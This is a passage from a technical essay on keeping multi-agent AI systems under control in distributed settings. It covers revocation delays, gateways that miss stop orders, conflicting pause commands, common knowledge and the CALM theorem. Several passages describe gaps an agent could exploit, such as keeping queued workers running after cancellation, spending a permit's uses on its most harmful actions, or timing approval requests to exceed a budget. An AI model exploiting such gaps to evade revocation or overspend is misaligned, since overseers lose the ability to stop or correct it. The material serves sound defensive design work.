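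GitHub offers a version guard. According to its *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), projects that dismiss outdated reviews now lose an approval whenever the merge base changes after the review. The merge base is the earlier version of the program that reviewers compare a proposed change against. Bazarova's *Why are my reviews being dismissed in my pipeline* explains the result to users of a deployment tool. A team approves several changes, merges one, and finds that the other approvals are void although nobody has touched those changes. Many of these dismissals are probably unnecessary, but the caution has a purpose because two changes to separate files can still break a program together. Rerunning the tests on the combined program would be closer to a condition guard, to the extent that the tests cover what the reviewer cared about.

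### Approvals that a recheck keeps cancelling

Rechecking a rule after approval prevents violations but can waste the reviewer's work. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng and Wu (2026) tested transfers that waited one second for approval while competing transfers drew on the same budget. When the system only rechecked the budget after approval, no transfer broke the limit, but competing transfers always used the money first, so every pending approval was lost. The test guaranteed this competition, so most teams would lose fewer approvals.

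The system can instead reserve the money when it sends the request to the reviewer. In Peng and Wu's test, reservations kept every pending approval valid, and the system refused the competing transfers at once. For the chair, the ledger would set aside 35 dollars while the reviewer decides and release the money if the reviewer refuses. Reservations need an expiry too, or a forgotten request will block part of the budget indefinitely.

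When a guard refuses an action, the agent's next step depends on what it learns about the reason. Zheng and colleagues tested four small models on refused actions that were never safe to repeat. The models tried again in 48.2 percent of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were shown a reading from a replica that might be behind. They did so in 26.6 percent when shown the actual current state, and in 5.2 percent when the message also explained that a condition had failed. Naming the condition and its current value reduced this to 1.6 percent. The guard would also stop the repeated attempts, but each one takes time, and an overseer who sees a string of them may think the agent is defiant when it is badly informed.

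## Stop orders and revocations that arrive late or conflict

An overseer pauses an agent or revokes a permission by writing to the shared state, and that write has to spread like any other. This can take up to 30 seconds between the two ledger replicas. A commit guard does not remove the delay, because it cannot apply an order before receiving it.

Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission granted earlier. Agents and tools usually keep a copy of each permission so that they don't have to ask before every action. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) compares these copies to those in a processor's cache and calculates how many actions an agent can still take after a central authority revokes its permission.

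### How many actions can follow a revocation

Suppose an agent takes *v* actions per tick, the unit of time in Parakhin's simulator. The largest number of actions it can take after a revocation depends on how it loses its copy of the permission.

- **Immediate broadcast.** The authority sends the revocation to all agents at once. If the message takes Δ ticks to arrive, the agent can take *v*Δ more actions.
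- **Check on use.** The agent's software asks every *c* ticks whether the permission still holds. In the worst case the revocation comes just after a check, and the agent can take *v*(Δ + *c*) more actions.
- **Timed expiry.** The permission lapses after *L* ticks unless the authority renews it. If the revocation comes just after a renewal, the agent can take *vL* more actions.
- **Fixed number of uses.** A permit allows *n* actions, after which the agent must ask for a new one. If it had used *k* of them before the revocation, it can take *n* − *k* more, which is at most *n*.

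| Scheme | Calculation | Actions after the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate broadcast | 100 × 5 | 500 |
| Check on use | 100 × (1 + 23) | 2,400 |
| Timed expiry | 100 × 60 | 6,000 |
| Fixed number of uses | 50 | 50 |

The figure for check on use assumes a network delay of one tick. With the five ticks assumed for the broadcast, it would be 2,800.

These numbers come from a simulation in which one agent works at a constant speed and loses its permission at the worst moment. The simulation matched the formulas exactly, which those conditions guaranteed, so the match confirms only the arithmetic, not how real systems behave. If the revocation came at a random moment, timed expiry would allow about 3,000 actions on average and the permit about 25.

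The permit has the lowest figure only because this agent is so fast. An agent that takes 5.4 seconds per step, as in *S-Bus*, could take about 11 actions before a 60-second expiry, but a 50-use permit would let it take 50 actions over four and a half minutes. Parakhin also simulated ten slower agents in a bank, where the broadcast let through an average of 15 actions, timed expiry 30, the permits 32 and the periodic checks 35. A permit can have both an expiry time and a use limit, and it ends at whichever comes first.

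The limit of 50 applies to each permit, so four agents with one permit each can take 200 actions after the overseer revokes all four. If two tool servers count the uses of one permit separately, they may accept 100 between them, because neither can check the total alone. The limit also applies regardless of what the actions do, so an agent that wants to cause damage can choose its 50 most harmful actions. To enforce a shared budget, the permit would have to count dollars instead of uses.

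The table doesn't show that broadcast's limit of 500 holds only if the message arrives. An agent that loses contact with the authority but can still reach the shop may continue indefinitely. A permit with an expiry or a limited number of uses runs out without any message.

### Six stages from the order to its effect

After sending a revocation, the overseer needs to know when it has taken effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, study systems in which agents reach their tools through gateways, programs that check each call against a stored permission. The authority sends a revocation to receivers, and each receiver passes it on to its own gateways. The paper divides this path into six stages.

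| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0, issued | The authority has recorded the revocation | No other machine has it yet |
| C1, queued | The sender has saved the message for delivery | The message may not arrive |
| C2, acknowledged | The receiver has confirmed the message | The receiver may fail before saving it |
| C3, stored | The receiver has verified and saved the message | The message may not reach the gateways |
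| C4, enforced | Every gateway has installed the refusal and sent a receipt | A forbidden effect may still occur by another route |
| C5, effect prevented | No forbidden effect has appeared behind any gateway during a set period | A gateway missing from the list, or a later call, may cause one |

A revocation counts as complete only if the authority has issued it, every listed gateway has enforced it, and a separate check of the files and databases has found no forbidden effect during the period.

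Liu, Yu and Zhang prove that confirmations from the first four stages can't establish this. The authority, the sender and the receivers can report exactly the same things in two different runs. In one run, every gateway installs the refusal. In the other, a receiver fails to pass the order to one gateway, and that gateway lets a call through. A program that has only the reports as input must give the same answer for both runs, so it is wrong about one of them.

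The proof doesn't apply if gateways refuse all calls after going a while without a message from their receiver. The overseer could then rely on silence, but any network fault that lasted that long would also stop permitted work.

The researchers produced such a failure on 16 machines in Amazon's cloud. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent each revocation to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. A firewall rule blocked receiver B from contacting its gateways but left all other connections open. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation. Of the 225 calls that followed, 112 went through, and each of those wrote a file or a database row. After the researchers removed the rule and the revocation reached the remaining gateways, the gateways refused all 225 calls.

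The share of about 50 percent follows from the test design. The researchers sent the calls to the gateways in rotation, so they knew in advance that 112 would go to receiver B's four gateways. They got the same count in all 30 repetitions, and in 30 more on a newly built set of machines. This is strong evidence that a stored order can fail to take effect at a gateway, but it doesn't show how often that happens in practice.

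In a further test, a live, unmodified benchmark agent running GPT-4.1 mini worked on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. When its first tool call finished, the researchers revoked its permission and waited for both receivers to verify the order before letting the agent see the result.

| Condition | Runs with further calls | Further calls | Calls allowed | Changes to files or databases |
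|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order enforced at the gateways | 17 of 20 | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Order stored but not enforced | 18 of 20 | 344 | 344 | 145 |

The agent made far fewer calls when the gateways refused them, perhaps because it soon gave up. Refusing calls at the gateway may therefore block the agent's actions and also reduce how much an overseer has to pursue it. The agent solved its task in only 4 of the 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation, so the test shows more about what a struggling agent attempts than about what a competent one achieves.

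Overseers can't rely on the sender to repair a missed handover. In a related test, Keycloak recorded an acknowledged revocation as delivered and had nothing left to resend, although one gateway still allowed every call. Something else has to trigger the repair, such as a missing gateway receipt. An overseer's display should therefore show "four of eight gateways have confirmed" instead of "revoked".

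### Work already under way

Some work continues after the overseer stops the agent that started it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) compares what several agent frameworks do when a user cancels a tool call. In Python, cancellation stops a tool written as a coroutine, a routine that the program can interrupt at set points where it pauses. If the same tool runs on a separate worker thread, it finishes and takes effect anyway. In Node, which runs JavaScript, even a tool written in the interruptible style takes effect after cancellation. The user usually can't see which case applies.

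Work can also leave the agent's machine. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists subtasks on other machines, messages in queues, scheduled jobs, reservations, and permissions the agent has passed to others. Suppose agent 1 has reserved the 30-dollar licence and queued a message telling a remote worker to complete the purchase. The overseer cancels the task, revokes the agent's permission and sees its process end. All three confirmations are true, but the worker then reads the message and buys the licence.

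Stopping the worker isn't always appropriate, since it may also serve another project. Zhu and Wang would let a shared job continue only if the system switches it, in a single step, to another current permission that is sufficient by itself. Otherwise the worker could use the other project's authority to finish the cancelled purchase.

Their goal is quiescence, a state in which the revoked permission can cause no new effects and the system has accounted for all the effects it caused earlier. First, the authority makes a cut, retiring the permission so that nobody can issue or extend anything under it. Then every place where an effect can occur, such as a shop's order system, installs a fence that refuses any later operation under the retired permission.

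Operations can still get through after the cut but before a provider's fence is in place. That provider must supply a receipt for each one, or the overseer won't know what to undo. For every message sent between providers under the old permission, the system must also record that the recipient accepted it, a fence blocked it, or it expired. Otherwise every provider could correctly report that it has no work left while the purchase is still in transit between two of them.

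Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts:

- **Quiescent** requires complete evidence that no path to a new effect remains.
- **Not quiescent** means that the evidence identifies a live job, an undelivered message or a similar obstacle.
- **Indeterminate** means that evidence is missing or contradictory and no specific obstacle is known.

Neither conflicting reports nor a timeout counts as evidence that a stop order succeeded. If a shop offers no way to query its pending orders or fence them off, the verdict stays indeterminate however long the overseer waits. That verdict is correct, but it could be very common, because an ordinary shop has little reason to build fencing for other people's agents.

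The researchers tried the method in 17 scripted cases on a local program, with no real provider. In the cases that isolate the fence's role, a worker scheduled an effect, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the effect anyway. The effect went through in both cases with cancellation alone and in the one case with a cut but no fence. The system refused the effect in both cases with a cut and a fence. It also refused the effect after a restart, and when a second process tried to use a copy of the ledger from before the cut. These cases show that adding the fence stopped the effect, but not whether real services could supply the evidence the method needs.

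### Retracted plans and the work built on them

An overseer may also withdraw information, such as a plan, after other agents have used it. Khan tested this with language models in three roles. A planner wrote a plan for an ambiguous support ticket, an executor read the plan and recorded a result, and a supervisor could then retract the plan. Khan ran 200 sessions with each of three models.

| Model | Retracted plans | Sessions in which the executor's result survived cascading aborts |
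|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 200 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31 of 200 | 84.5% |
| Llama 3.2 | 89 of 200 | 55.5% |

Khan then compared two ways of handling the 120 retractions. When the system removed only the plan, the executor's result remained in all 120 sessions, although its basis was gone. With cascading aborts, the system records which results depend on which readings and cancels everything that depends on a retracted item. This left no unsupported results but discarded 20 percent of all the executors' work.

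Both outcomes follow from the design, because the executor always read the plan before the supervisor could retract it. The retraction rates are more informative. Supervisors built on different models rejected from none to almost half of the plans, so the choice of supervisor largely determines how much finished work a team loses. Teams lose more work when task chains are longer. In Khan's scripted tests with chains of five tasks, retracting the first task cancelled the other four.

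A cascade can also cancel good work, because the system records that an agent read the plan but not whether the plan affected the result. In Khan's earlier replay, the editor's decisions didn't depend on what it had read, but a cascade would still have discarded its work. Like any other abort, a cascade cannot undo actions in the outside world.

### Old permissions and new content

The order in which a revocation and other changes arrive can matter as much as the delay. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores and checks permissions for Google services such as Drive, Photos and YouTube. The system keeps copies of its permission lists in data centres around the world, which creates what the paper calls the "new enemy" problem.

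"Zanzibar: Google's Consistent, Global Authorization System" gives an example in which Alice removes Bob from the list of people who may read a document, then asks Charlie to add new material to it. If Bob's request reaches a server that has the new material but still uses the old list, Bob can read the new material. The same could happen with a team of agents. An overseer revokes agent 3's access to a folder and then tells agent 1 to store a new supplier password there. Agent 3 can read the password if the server checks its request against the old list.

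Causal consistency would not reliably prevent this, because Alice may ask Charlie by phone, outside the store. Zanzibar instead relies on a database whose timestamps follow the real order of events, even when people coordinate outside the system. It uses a version token called a zookie as follows.

1. Alice removes Bob, and the database gives this change the timestamp *T*₀.
2. When Charlie saves the new material, his application asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a token with a timestamp *T*₁, which is later than *T*₀.
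3. The application stores the token together with the new material.
4. When Bob asks to read the material, the application sends the token along with the permission check. Zanzibar must then use a list from some time *T*₂ that is no earlier than *T*₁.

Since *T*₂ ≥ *T*₁ > *T*₀, the list that Zanzibar uses includes Bob's removal. The token requires only a recent enough list, not the latest one, so Zanzibar can answer most checks from a nearby copy. Pang and colleagues report that it answers more than 95 percent of them within 10 milliseconds.

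The token protects the new material, but doesn't by itself revoke Bob's access to the old version at once. A check that carries only the older version's token may still use a list from before his removal. To enforce a revocation immediately, the application has to receive the revocation's token and then send it with every later check. This is easier for new tasks, because an orchestrator can attach the token to each task it hands out after the revocation, while an agent halfway through an earlier task still has the earlier token.

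### Opposite orders from two overseers

With more than one overseer, orders can conflict as well as arrive late. Suppose overseer 1 sees agent 3 sending passwords to a stranger and enters "pause" at replica A at 12:00:05. Overseer 2 reads replica B, where agent 3 seems to be waiting for routine clearance, and enters "continue" at 12:00:12. The replicas exchange updates at 12:00:30 and must settle on one of the two orders.

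If the last write wins, both replicas settle on "continue". Overseer 2 has cancelled a pause without knowing about it, which is a lost update. Since the replicas agree, the display shows no sign of a mistake. Clock errors make this worse. If overseer 1's clock is ten seconds slow, a pause issued five seconds after the clearance is timestamped five seconds before it and discarded.

If refusal wins, a pause overrides any permission to continue, regardless of which came later. This handles the example correctly, but a simple version of the rule never lets an agent resume. The usual remedy is to give each pause an identifier and have each "continue" order cancel only the pauses whose identifiers it lists. Overseer 2's order lists none, so the pause remains, and overseer 1 can lift it after investigating. A conflict-free replicated data type can apply this rule at every replica. The agent stays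 paused until somebody has lifted every pause, even if an overseer who issued one is unavailable. A faulty or hostile overseer can also halt the whole team.

Refusal isn't always the safer choice either. Pausing an agent halfway through a database repair may leave customers without service. In some conflicts, neither order is a refusal, as when one overseer tells an agent to restore Monday's backup and another tells it to restore Tuesday's.

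With one authority, all orders go through the same program, which applies them one at a time. It could still apply "continue" after the pause and undo it, so it also has to check whether the agent's status has changed since the overseer read it. Pang and colleagues describe such a check for competing permission changes in Zanzibar. A program reads all the entries for an object, including a special lock entry, and Zanzibar accepts the program's changes only if nobody has altered the lock entry since. With a check like this, the authority would refuse Overseer 2's "continue", and Overseer 2 would read the status again and see the pause.

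| Situation | Last write wins | Refusal wins, with named pauses | One authority that checks versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer 2 enters "continue" without having seen the pause | The agent continues | The agent stays paused | The authority rejects "continue" |
| Overseer 1 finds that the alarm was false and lifts the pause | The agent continues | The agent continues | The agent continues |
| The network separates overseer 1 from the authority and from replica B | A pause works only on overseer 1's side | A pause works only on overseer 1's side | Overseer 1 cannot pause any agent |

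The last case is the main weakness of a single authority, since an overseer may need to stop an agent when the system is failing. A standby authority can take over, but if the original is still running and has only lost its connection, the two may issue opposite orders, each acting as if it were the only one. Parakhin assumes one reliable authority and leaves this "split-brain" case to future work.

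### Why a simultaneous stop cannot be guaranteed

When stopping only part of a team would do damage, the overseer may want all agents to stop at the same moment or none to stop. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, show that no exchange of messages can guarantee this if messages may get lost.

In the coordinated attack problem, two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn, but won't attack without knowing that B got the message. B sends a confirmation, but now won't attack without knowing that A got it. Each further confirmation leaves its sender with the same uncertainty about whether it arrived.

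Suppose some procedure works with *k* + 1 delivered messages, but none works with *k*. The sender of the last message has to attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the recipient must attack even if the message didn't arrive. So *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. No procedure works with zero messages, because the generals have no plan to attack unless they communicate, so none works with any number. The same argument applies to two agents that must stop together.

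What the generals lack is common knowledge. Let *E*φ mean that everyone in a group knows the fact φ, and *E*²φ that everyone knows that everyone knows it. Common knowledge is the endless conjunction

*C*φ = *E*φ ∧ *E*²φ ∧ *E*³φ ∧ …

Halpern and Moses prove that if generals are guaranteed to attack together, they must have common knowledge of the attack when it happens. Each delivered message adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows", so no finite number of messages is enough. They also prove that where delivery isn't guaranteed, a group can have common knowledge only of what would have been common knowledge if no message had arrived. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) extends the common knowledge requirement to simultaneous actions in general. If agents may stop together only on an overseer's order, that order must be common knowledge among them when they stop.

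A shared clock partly solves this problem. As Halpern and Moses note, everyone who can see the same clock has common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock. Designers can therefore build in a pause at the start of every hour, and agents with synchronised clocks will stop together without receiving any message. This works for stops planned in advance, but not for one the overseer decides on at 4:52. If the five o'clock pause depends on a message, the agents may again fail to stop together, because the message may reach only some of them.

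Halpern and Moses also consider weaker goals that many systems can meet. One is that every agent eventually stops, which the overseer can achieve by repeating the order until each agent confirms it, as long as messages get through at some point. A stronger goal is that all agents stop within a fixed time of one another, which requires a known limit on the delivery delay. Permissions that expire can stop the whole team by a deadline even if no message arrives, but an agent that misses a renewal may stop well before the others.

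A high probability that every agent receives a stop order is often good enough. If one message in a hundred gets lost, independently of the others, the chance that an agent misses all three copies of an order is one in a million. For a team of four, the chance that at least one agent misses all three is about four in a million. The true risk is probably higher, because a broken network connection can lose all the copies at once.

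The overseer can also sequence its stop orders so that a partial stop does no harm. Suppose agent 1 copies records into a new database while agent 2 deletes them from the old one on a fixed schedule. If only agent 1 stops, agent 2 may delete records that nobody has copied, whereas if only agent 2 stops, some records exist twice for a while. The overseer should therefore pause agent 2, wait for its confirmation and then pause agent 1. This doesn't require common knowledge, since only the overseer has to know that agent 2 has stopped before it tells agent 1 to pause.

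## Which oversight decisions need coordination

Coordination means waiting for other participants before going on, as when an overseer pauses agent 2 and waits for its confirmation before pausing agent 1. Coordination could prevent many of the errors described so far, but it slows the agents and stops them when a participant is unreachable, so it helps to know which decisions are safe without it. Database researchers have found that a decision is safe without coordination exactly when no further information could overturn it.

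### The CALM theorem

*Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) compares two problems that look almost the same. In deadlock detection, several machines search for cycles of tasks that are waiting for one another. Each machine has information about only some of the waiting tasks, and the machines share that information. A machine that finds a cycle can report it immediately, because nothing the other machines add will remove the cycle. In garbage collection, the machines search for data to delete because no program refers to it any more. A machine that finds no reference to an item can't safely delete the item yet, because another machine may have a reference to it.

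Deadlock detection is monotone and garbage collection is not. A program *P* is monotone if, for any two sets of input facts *S* and *T*,

*S* ⊆ *T* ⇒ *P*(*S*) ⊆ *P*(*T*).

A program is monotone if more input can add conclusions but never remove one. By the CALM theorem (short for "consistency as logical monotonicity"), a program has a consistent implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotone. Ameloot and colleagues proved this for programs written as database queries.

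"Consistent" here means that the outcome doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive. Readings can still be stale, so a machine may detect a deadlock late. In the proof, "coordination" means only the messages that a program must send however the data is distributed. Even a machine that holds every reference must query the others for more, because its own data can't establish that none are missing.

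Monotone programs need no coordination because any conclusion from part of the input still holds when the rest arrives, and once all machines have all the input, they have the same conclusions. The converse, that a program needing no coordination must be monotone, is harder to prove. If a program isn't monotone, some conclusion follows from *S* but not from a larger input *T*. A machine that has received only *S* can't determine whether the rest of *T* exists, so it has to establish that nothing else is coming before it outputs the conclusion.

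A monotone conclusion resembles a stable property, which stays true once it is true, but a claim can be stable without being a monotone conclusion. "No agent opened the file yesterday" is a claim about the past, so its truth can no longer change, but it isn't a monotone conclusion because a log entry that arrives late can refute it.

*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) applies the theorem to language-model agents that share a notebook. The agents need coordination if they can edit or retract entries, but if they can only append entries, they don't have to wait for one another and all copies will end up the same. This guarantee covers the notebook's contents but not what agents do with them, so agents that share an append-only list of purchases can still overspend.

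Meiklejohn thought nobody had published this connection, but *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) had made it two months earlier. Ju gave ten team tasks to three models, with and without an orchestrator that planned the work and reconciled conflicts. Without the orchestrator, no model produced a valid result on the four tasks that divide a limited resource, such as a budget. On the other six tasks, GPT-4.1 mini always produced one, and the two Claude models did in 60 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the task. The failures on the four resource tasks are largely due to the test's design, because the uncoordinated agents saw only their own subtasks and nobody reviewed the combined result.

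Ju also classified 65 common business workflows and judged 48 of them monotone. The other 17 allocate something limited, such as money, staff or stock. The classification depends on how one divides the work into subtasks, but it suggests that agent teams will need coordination mainly for joint rules about budgets and quotas.

### Hellerstein's three-voter election

*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem from database queries to any task that can be described as a table of inputs and permitted outputs. Its main example is an election in which three voters each cast one ballot for *a* or *b* and cannot change it. The result is the candidate with a majority, or "no majority yet".

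| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | – | – | No majority yet |
| *a* | *a* | – | *a* wins |
| *a* | *b* | – | No majority yet |
| *a* | *b* | *a* | *a* wins |
| *a* | *b* | *b* | *b* wins |

This election is monotone. Another ballot can turn "no majority yet" into a winner, but it can't change the winner once there is one. After two ballots for *a*, an official can announce the result without waiting for the third voter.

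Now suppose that every announcement must be final. If the official announces "no majority" after one ballot for each candidate, the third ballot will contradict it. The official can make the announcement safely only by closing the polls, which rules out a win for either candidate. Hellerstein calls such a decision a commitment: it irrevocably rules out a possible outcome, and no remaining outcome includes what was lost. The two versions of the election differ only in whether "no majority" is provisional or final.

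An overseer's report can be ambiguous in the same way. Reporting "There is no violation" requires a commitment, but reporting "I have found no violation so far" does not, because a violation found later only adds to that report.

Hellerstein also covers tasks with several permitted outputs. Let *P*(*i*) be the set of outputs permitted for the input *i*. A task is "lifted monotone" if, whenever an input *j* contains everything in *i*, every finite selection of outputs from *P*(*i*) has an output in *P*(*j*) that includes them all. This applies when *j* = *i* too, so different outputs for the same input must also be compatible. By the theorem, a task's possible runs can be reconciled, whatever input arrives, exactly when the task is lifted monotone.

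Suppose two overseers each list some of the transcripts that look suspicious. Any such list is acceptable, and so is the combination of two lists, so neither overseer has to wait for the other. If they must instead award the last 30 dollars to either agent 1 or agent 3, either award is acceptable, but making both is not. Without coordination, one overseer could choose agent 1 while the other chooses agent 3.

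The overseers can avoid conflicting decisions by agreeing first or by letting only one of them decide. Hellerstein points out that a participant can make a commitment without coordination if nobody else is allowed to make it. For example, only the voter can commit their own vote to *a* or *b*, so they can do so even when the network is down.

### Eight questions an overseer might ask

The table below applies the theorem to oversight. It assumes that records only grow, so nobody deletes a log entry and a refund is a new entry. Much of this is inference, so the last column gives the closest published example where there is one. For the question about remaining money, that example is *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), which notes that spending a shared unit in one place removes an option everywhere else.

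| Question | Is a "yes" monotone? | What a late record could do to a "yes" | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has any agent ever touched this file? | Yes | Add another case | Inference |
| Has spending, before refunds, passed 100 dollars? | Yes | Raise the total further | Hellerstein's test of whether a count has reached ten |
| Has any reviewer objected? | Yes | Add another objection | Inference |
| Have these four agents each reported a permanent stop? | Yes | Nothing | Hellerstein's check that all participants are ready |
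| Is no agent touching this file now? | No | Show that an agent had opened it | Inference |
| Is there still money left? | No | Show a purchase that used it up | Zhu and Wang on shared budgets |
| Have all agents stopped? | No | Reveal an unlisted agent or a restart | Inference |
| Does nothing use this file any more? | No | Show a task that needs it | Hellerstein and Alvaro on garbage collection |

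The last four questions are about whether something is absent, which an overseer can't confirm from part of the records. The first three are about whether something exists, so one record can be enough for a final "yes", but a "no" can change as more records arrive. If replica B shows 105 dollars of purchases, the team has passed the limit, however far behind the replica is. If it shows 60, the team may still have passed the limit, because the replica may be missing some purchases.

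An overseer can raise an alarm or pause an agent using an out-of-date view of the shared state, because missing records may delay an alarm but can't make it false. Approving a purchase or letting an agent resume usually requires confirming that some problem is absent, and a record that hasn't arrived yet could show that the problem exists.

The wording of the two questions about stopping affects what the overseer has to check. If the list of agents is fixed at four and nobody can reverse a stop, the overseer only has to collect four reports. If agents can start helpers, there may be no complete list, and an overseer who has heard from every known agent may have missed one.

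The assumption that records only grow is also easy to break. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe Amazon's shopping cart, which kept additions and deletions as two growing sets so that servers could merge them in any order. The cart's contents are the additions minus the deletions, so they can still shrink. A ledger with separate entries for purchases and refunds behaves the same way. Its copies can be merged in any order, but the statement "spending after refunds has passed 100 dollars" may stop being true when a refund arrives.

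### Whether an irreversible approval always needs coordination

The theorem suggests a general argument about approvals. No source cited here makes it in this form, so it is an inference.

1. An irreversible approval cannot be taken back.
2. It rests on an all-clear, such as "nobody else has spent the money" or "no reviewer objects".
3. Later information can overturn an all-clear.
4. An overseer who must never approve wrongly therefore has to coordinate before approving.

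Many actions are reversible, and the argument for coordination doesn't apply to them. An overseer can let an agent edit a draft without asking anyone, because a late objection can still lead to a correction. Shops often take this approach. Hellerstein and Alvaro note that a shop may sell an item without checking the stock everywhere, then send the customer an apology and a coupon if the item has run out. Zhu and Wang caution that such compensation is weaker than prevention. A refund for a duplicate purchase can fail, cost money or leave some damage, and the team has still exceeded its budget. An overseer should therefore treat an action as reversible only if someone has a reliable way to reverse it.

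The second premise fails when the approval depends on something that has happened rather than on an absence. If the rule is that two named reviewers must sign a particular version of a program, the overseer can approve the release as soon as both signatures arrive, because no late message can change the fact that they signed. If the rule adds "and neither has withdrawn the signature", the approval again depends on an absence. Designers of an approval process can therefore avoid some coordination by choosing different conditions, but they may lose protection. Without the added clause, a reviewer who discovers a fault after signing cannot stop the release.

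A time limit can weaken the third premise. Suppose every purchase reaches replica B within 31 seconds and no agent may buy anything after noon. At 12:00:31 the overseer has every purchase and can total them without asking anyone, provided the agents' clocks are correct and the delivery deadline holds. If messages can take any length of time, receiving no more of them doesn't show that there were no more purchases. Zhu and Wang give an example in which a team may make two payments, one by worker A and one by worker B.

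1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The program in charge stops waiting, assumes that A's payment failed and returns A's share to the common budget.
4. B spends the returned share.
5. A's original payment goes through, which makes three payments.

A longer timeout would make this less likely but not impossible, since a failed payment and a slow one look the same to the program. The safe course is to keep the money reserved until the payment service confirms that the payment didn't go through and can't go through later.

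Hellerstein argues that declaring a record closed is itself a commitment, like closing the polls. The declaration therefore needs coordination at the moment of closing, even though it also seems to remove the third premise, because nothing can be added to a closed record. The closure must also bind the people and programs it concerns. Unlike an election official refusing a late ballot, an overseer who closes the ledger at noon can't refuse a purchase that a shop accepted at 11:59. To be sure of the total, the overseer needs each agent to confirm that it has stopped buying and has reported everything.

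Closing a record is easier when one participant knows everything in it. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a checkout message that lists every earlier change the customer made to the cart. A server completes the order once it has received all the listed changes, without having to find out whether there are others. An agent's final report could likewise list all its log entries, so that an overseer could tell whether any were missing. The method extends to a team of agents only if the overseer has a complete list of them.

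Finally, the conclusion applies to an overseer who must never be wrong, and many can accept some errors. If relevant writes occur once every ten minutes on average, a replica 30 seconds behind has a 4.9 percent chance of missing a write, according to the formula for outdated readings.

If each miss cost 30 dollars, the average loss would be about 1.50 dollars per approval, which may be less than the cost of waiting. If each miss destroyed a database worth 10,000 dollars, the average loss would be about 490 dollars. Hellerstein and Alvaro leave open whether a statistical version of the theorem exists, so an overseer has to make such estimates case by case. An agent that wants to exceed its budget could also make the estimate too low by requesting approval just after a purchase that the overseer can't see yet.

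The argument for coordination applies to approvals that are irreversible, depend on something being absent, and must never be wrong, in systems that cannot reliably deliver updates by a deadline. Asking everyone once is not enough in these cases, because the answer can change between the read and the action. Coordination has to last until the action takes effect. For a purchase, this could mean reserving the money.

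### Invariant confluence

The theorem can also help decide which changes agents may make without waiting. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) starts from an invariant, a rule that every state of the database must satisfy. Joint rules such as the 100-dollar limit are invariants. A set of operations is invariant confluent if separately valid changes always stay valid when merged. More exactly, for any two states *D*₁ and *D*₂ that the operations can reach from the same starting state without breaking the rule on the way, merging *D*₁ and *D*₂ must give a state that also satisfies the rule.

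Purchases under a spending limit fail this test. The licence and desk purchases each brought the total on their own replica to 90 dollars, which was within the limit, but the merged total of 120 dollars exceeded it.

Bailis and colleagues prove that replicas can do without coordination and still always answer, eventually agree and never break a given rule if and only if their operations are invariant confluent, meaning that changes that are valid separately are also valid together. Each replica then only has to check its own changes. If the operations are not invariant confluent, two replicas that cannot communicate might each receive a change that is valid alone but not in combination with the other. Neither can tell whether the other has made its change, so each must either wait or risk breaking the rule.

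The result depends on the operation as well as the rule. The following table adapts some of their findings to a team of agents.

| Rule | Needs coordination | Needs none |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending is at most 100 dollars | Recording a purchase | Recording a refund |
| No two files have the same number | Choosing a specific number | Taking any number from a range reserved for one agent |
| Every task belongs to an existing project | Deleting a project alone | Adding a task, or deleting a project with all its tasks |
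| No record contains a forbidden value | Nothing | Any change |

The rule about file numbers applies to the two coding agents that each created a migration numbered 267. If one had used only odd numbers and the other only even ones, neither file would have replaced the other. But migrations usually have to run in sequence, and splitting the numbers this way doesn't determine which should run first. Bailis and colleagues find that strictly sequential numbering needs coordination.

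The last row is relevant to the Kubernetes cluster where one agent copied a faulty image while another was removing it. The rule "no new deployment may use this image" concerns one record at a time, so the cluster could have refused the faulty copy without either agent knowing about the other. That would have required someone to write the rule down when they found the fault, and the rule to reach the program that enforces it before the copy was made. An explicit rule may therefore be enough to prevent some errors that look like coordination failures.

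The method's main weakness is that it protects only the rules people have written down. It also requires knowing which operations will run. That is harder with agents than with ordinary programs, though designers could restrict agents to a fixed set of tools and check each tool against each rule. Bailis and colleagues found that only two of the twelve rules in TPC-C, a benchmark that simulates a wholesaler, needed coordination. Both required order numbers to be sequential.

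Bailis and colleagues left open how their criterion, invariant confluence, relates to the CALM theorem. Hellerstein has since shown that one can translate any set of operations and its rule into a table of inputs and permitted outputs. The operations are invariant confluent exactly when that table is lifted monotone.

### Escrow turns a joint limit into local ones

Agents that spend from a shared limit need to coordinate, but not necessarily on every purchase. Under escrow, a method that O'Neil described in 1986, the system divides the remaining amount among the agents in advance, and each may spend only its own share. If 40 dollars are left and four agents get 10 dollars each, they can't spend more than 40 dollars in total, however late their messages arrive, and no agent has to know what the others have bought. The overseer can also check each agent's record separately, because the shared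 limit has become four individual limits.

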